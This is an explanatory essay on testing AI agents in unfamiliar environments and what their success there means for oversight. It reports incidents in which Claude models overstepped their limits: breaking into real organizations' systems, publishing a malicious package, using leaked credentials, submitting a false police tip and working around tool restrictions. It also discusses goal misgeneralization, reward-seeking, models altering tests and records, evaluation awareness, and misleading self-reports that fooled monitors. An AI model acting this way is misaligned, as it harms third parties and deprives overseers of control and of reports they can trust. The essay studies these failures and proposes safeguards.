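An evaluator could quiz the agent on the fictional chip by giving it the contents of the registers and asking what they would be after a certain instruction. The agent should answer without the simulator, because otherwise it could run the instruction. Some questions should cover instructions it never needed. If it answers these correctly in version 4, it explored beyond the tasks. If it can predict the effects of every instruction but still writes poor programs, it has trouble with planning or programming, not with learning how the chip works.

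### What a new environment costs

Each use of a test makes it less new, even if the tester keeps it secret, because running a company's model on the tasks sends them to the company's servers. Replacing a test by hand is slow, and Hume spent two weeks designing his first test.

A program that generates chips at random can easily make replacements, but they won't be as novel as the original. A developer who knows the design can train on thousands of similar chips, and success on the next one would then only show generalization within a known family. The tester could reserve a few chips with different mechanisms and use each of them once.

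Keeping a test secret also prevents other researchers from checking a result. *Schema*, for instance, could evaluate its harness only on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. One compromise is to publish a test after its last official use, so that others can look for faults in the tasks.

Making an environment strange also makes it less realistic. Hume regretted that his puzzles no longer resembled real work, but wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". A company that wants to know whether an agent can program its next chip would learn more from a realistic test, even though the agent will already know many of the techniques. A chip on which ADD subtracts is a better test of whether the agent follows the manual. Running both tests would show whether success in the strange environment predicts success in the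 realistic one.

No one outside an AI company can prove that something was absent from a model's training data. Probes like those for SWE-bench can show that a model has memorized a solution, but a model that can't reproduce the solution may still have learned from it. Wu and colleagues accepted that they could not be certain how rarely a model had encountered their altered conditions.

People inside the company can search the training data, but they may miss material that presents the same solution in different words. If the tester generates a chip at random after the model's release, the training data can't contain an exact copy. It may still contain similar chips, and the tester can only describe the ones they know of and show how the agent's score changes as the test chip becomes less like them.

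## What success in unfamiliar settings means for oversight

A company that gives an agent access to its own systems needs to know more than whether the agent can do the work. It also needs to know that the agent will respect its limits and stop when it can't finish a task within them. One argument holds that success in new environments makes this hard to establish:

1. An agent can act competently in a setting where nobody has tested it.
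2. The evidence that it behaves well comes from settings where people have tested it.
3. The people who oversee it may know the new setting less well than it does.
4. So the evidence may not cover its conduct there, and its overseers may not notice if it behaves badly.

The first premise now holds in at least some settings. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of secret puzzle games by trial and error, and weaker agents navigated disguised repositories.

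The second premise is true almost by definition when a developer first releases a model. Later use adds evidence if someone checks what the agent did. How much the premise matters depends on how well the tests cover the ways people will use the agent, and that coverage can be poor. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its tests before release had shown no sign of misconduct this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no solution within the permitted scope.

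The third premise holds in some settings and not in others. Engineers who designed a chip know it far better than an agent that has read the manual. But overseers can also be wrong about basic facts. In all four incidents, the model's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and saw plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic found out much later, and did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August.

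If the first two premises hold, there is a gap in the evidence, and the third affects whether anyone notices what happens in that gap. The argument leaves open whether agents behave worse in new settings. That depends on whether good conduct generalizes along with skill, and experiments with a simple video game show that it may not.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. A program generates the levels. The character starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. With enough training levels, agents learned to play almost perfectly on all of them.

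In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these, then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right and getting the coin had always led to the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

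Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developers trained it for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here means what the behaviour is directed at, without implying a conscious wish.

The score alone can make the problem look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. The coin is often on the way to the end of the level, and a baseline agent, included to show how often that happens, got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at staying alive.

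The original agents trained on a huge variety of levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Sometimes training leaves the right behaviour ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A developer who had meant "go to the line" would have discovered only in this test that the agent had not learned that goal.

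These agents were small networks that learned from a reward and received no instructions. A language model can interpret the instruction "collect the coin" using what it learned in pretraining, so it is much less likely to make this particular mistake. The experiments show that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. They are not evidence of how often this happens in current agents.

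### What an overseer would see

Skill and intended conduct can each carry over to a new setting or fail to, which gives four outcomes:

| Skill carries over | Intended conduct carries over | In CoinRun | What an overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent reaches the coin wherever it is | A finished task and a log with no broken rules |
| No | Yes | It heads for the coin and dies on the way | An obvious failure, or a request for help |
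| No | No | It heads for the end of the level and gets stuck | An obvious failure that looks like a lack of skill |
| Yes | No | It reaches the end without the coin | Often a finished task, with a broken rule somewhere in the log |

An overseer who checks only whether the agent finished can't distinguish the first outcome from the last. In CoinRun, the overseer can see that the agent missed the coin, but an agent at work may complete its task while harming someone else.

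When an agent behaves badly but lacks the skill to succeed, the bad conduct is easy to overlook because it causes no harm. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to buy one by using payment credentials and finding cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The failed attempt to pay was already a warning, but an overseer who treats such a failure as a lack of skill and responds with better tools or documentation may enable the agent to cause harm.

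### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

The four incidents happened in exercises where the model had instructions to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers more ordinary work. It describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

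Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to say it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost 12 weeks later.

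Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing records of past runs. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations and then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It was still under way in October. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents. The cases show that Claude does such things but can't be used to estimate a rate, because, as Rijo points out, the company didn't say how many cases it had found, how many records it had reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred.

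Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing Claude's training. Rijo reports that the new software blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested it. That is reassuring about those cases, but the next workaround may look different.

### Unfamiliarity or pressure to get past a restriction

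According to Fortune, Anthropic classes most of the cases of misbehavior as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This suggests that the main cause was pressure to complete the task. Unfamiliarity with real websites is a less likely cause, because web forms, access tokens and link shorteners are among the things a language model has read most about.

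The police tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the published account mentions no obstacle. Haiku 4.5 may have treated a real page as practice material, since its instructions were to make up tasks. That would be a mistake about the situation, even though the website was easy to use.

The cybersecurity incidents suggest that the cause differs between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.7 had apparently misjudged what it was allowed to do.

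Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. This looks more like determination to finish the task than confusion.

Such behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while it searched a simulated network for a protected piece of data. The model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. It stayed within scope in the other 34, so the setting alone didn't determine its conduct.

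A tester could separate the effects of pressure and unfamiliarity by varying them independently. Some agents would work on a familiar kind of website and others on an invented one, and on each site the task would either have a permitted solution or not. If agents broke rules mainly when no permitted solution existed, pressure would be the cause. If they broke rules more often on the invented site even when the task was equally easy, unfamiliarity would matter too. The two probably also reinforce each other, because an agent in an unfamiliar system runs into more dead ends and knows less about which ways around them are acceptable.

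The cases also show that a situation can be new to the testers without being new to the agent. Claude knew a lot about the websites and software it misused, but Anthropic lacked a test of how Claude behaves when it could use such knowledge to get around a limit.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Variety in training helped the CoinRun agents, but it may also favour strategies that developers don't want. One is reward-seeking, in which an agent works out what the scoring process will reward and does that, whether or not the developer wanted it.

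*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if an AI model is very unlikely to reason about reward at the start, enough variety in training can make such reasoning dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

To see how this can happen, suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely there as reward-seeking. Each of 20 training rounds then doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round.

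| Environments | Rounds in each | Weight of the local habit | Weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,048,576 |

With one environment, the local habit stays 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. With two, the strategies end up about equally likely. With 20, reward-seeking is more than 500 times as likely, because every round strengthened it, while only one round strengthened each local habit.

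The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training. By the same arithmetic, training favours any other strategy that works in every environment, such as reading the instructions carefully and following them. If the scoring always matches the developer's intentions, both strategies earn the same reward, so training in varied environments doesn't favour one over the other. Reward-seeking earns more if tricks sometimes score well, as when models altered the tests for Anthropic's fictional chip.

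This makes reward-seeking harder to correct than the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin. In CoinRun, developers could add levels where pursuing the wrong goal earned nothing. They can't easily build environments where pursuing the reward itself earns nothing, unless the agent misjudges how the scoring works. It is still unclear how strong this effect is in frontier models, but it is a reason not to assume that training in more environments will automatically make their behavior more reliable.

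### The case that good conduct also generalizes

Some good conduct is likely to carry over to unfamiliar settings. A language model can apply a rule such as "don't use other people's credentials" to a system it has not encountered before. Working habits also transfer. For example, training on office tasks made a model test its code more often. Asking for permission could transfer in the same way.

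The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's study of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Adding more environments that train for good conduct reduced this tendency on a held-out evaluation, where Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rates among the company's released models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Despite this large improvement, Anthropic still considers the rate concerning.

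Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model runs, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no incidents of that severity beyond the four it already knew about. Most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. The search can also miss cases, as an earlier search of about 141,000 records did.

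The models' misconduct was also narrow. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The internal research model in one incident stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. However, when the company reran that moment, the model continued in most of the runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Results from blackmail tests are mixed. In earlier experiments, models acting as agents threatened to blackmail people in fictional companies. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text about hostile AI and says newer models no longer show it. Training on ordinary chats had not been enough to prevent the threats when the model worked as an agent, so the conduct it learned in chat did not generalize to that setting.

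On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes further failures in new scenarios, including an agent that altered records and another that hid a change to code. The work was meant to find concrete examples, so it doesn't measure how common such failures are. It does show that an agent can do well on the original blackmail tests and still behave badly elsewhere, much as a harness can improve on the games used to develop it and hardly at all on others.

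On balance, good conduct seems to generalize, and training in more kinds of situation helps. But it doesn't yet generalize reliably enough for overseers to assume that an agent will behave well when it has real access and its task has no permitted solution.

### When an invented environment looks like a test

Evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it is probably in a test, makes all such evidence harder to interpret. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a financial crime. The model often said that it was in a test, and because the tests were many variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that it also recognized them when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

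New environments are particularly prone to looking like tests. A fictional chip with instructions called KOV and DEX, or a shop with an invented name and no other customers, may be new to the agent and still obviously a test. This hardly matters when testing skill, because the agent has the same reason to do its best whether or not it recognizes the test. But it matters a great deal for tests of conduct, because an agent may follow the rules only where it expects someone to be checking.

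Agents can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Mythos 5 justified its attack by stating that the real internet it had reached was simulated. In Anthropic's reconstructions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

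A model's stated view of its situation doesn't always drive its actions. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. The evidence was clear enough to interpret, but Mythos 5's commitment to the task seems to have distorted its interpretation.

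Testers can reduce the problem by observing the agent's behavior in a copy of the system where it will work, with realistic data and ordinary requests. They can also keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test. If the agent then behaves differently, its good results in obvious tests are poor evidence of how it will behave at work. If its behavior stays the same, those results are somewhat better evidence, though the agent may have noticed signs that the testers missed.

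### Precautions in a new setting

Limiting what the agent can do depends less on predicting its behavior than other precautions do. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity company NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that safety with agents is increasingly about governing "what authorities they possess, which actions require approval" and how to keep them within scope. In a new setting, an agent might be allowed to read a database but not change it, or to fill in a form but not submit it without a person, a rule that would have held back the police tip.

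The limits need to be in the software around the agent as well as in its instructions, because a written rule is one more restriction that the agent may work around. The instructions still matter: none of the prompts in the four cybersecurity incidents specified which systems were in scope, and Opus 4.7 attacked less often when it had clues about authorization. An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

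Overseers can then extend the permissions in stages, starting with a copy of the system, moving to the real one with approval for each important action, and later requiring fewer approvals. A clean record at one stage is weaker evidence than it may seem. If an agent breaks no rules in n independent runs, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could therefore be 1%, which would mean 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. If those runs came from only ten environments, and the agent behaves the same way every time in each, they amount to ten observations. The agent could then misbehave in up to about 26% of similar environments.

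The early stages should also include tasks that the agent can't finish within the rules. Without them, following the rules never conflicts with finishing the task, so we can't tell from a clean record whether the agent would still follow the rules if the two did conflict. The results of CoinRun agents have the same limitation when the coin is always at the end of the level. After the incidents, Anthropic added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. It should keep some of these exercises out of training and replace any it has used to correct a model, for the same reasons that apply to tests of skill.

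Checking an agent's actions while it works can catch some of what earlier tests miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In an unfamiliar setting, the people who receive such alerts may not recognize which actions are harmful without help from someone who knows the system.

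Overseers can also read an agent's notes, which can reveal a mistaken idea of the environment before it causes harm. Astra's notes, for example, recorded the rules and plans it had worked out in each game. An overseer could also adapt Task2Quiz's method to ask an agent which systems it is allowed to change and how it knows. But Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions about its incident, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

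An agent's account of its own actions can mislead the people and systems overseeing it. In July, Anthropic reported, largely on the basis of what the models had written, that they had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. Some automated monitors that read the models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who examines the actions and their results before reading the agent's explanation is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.
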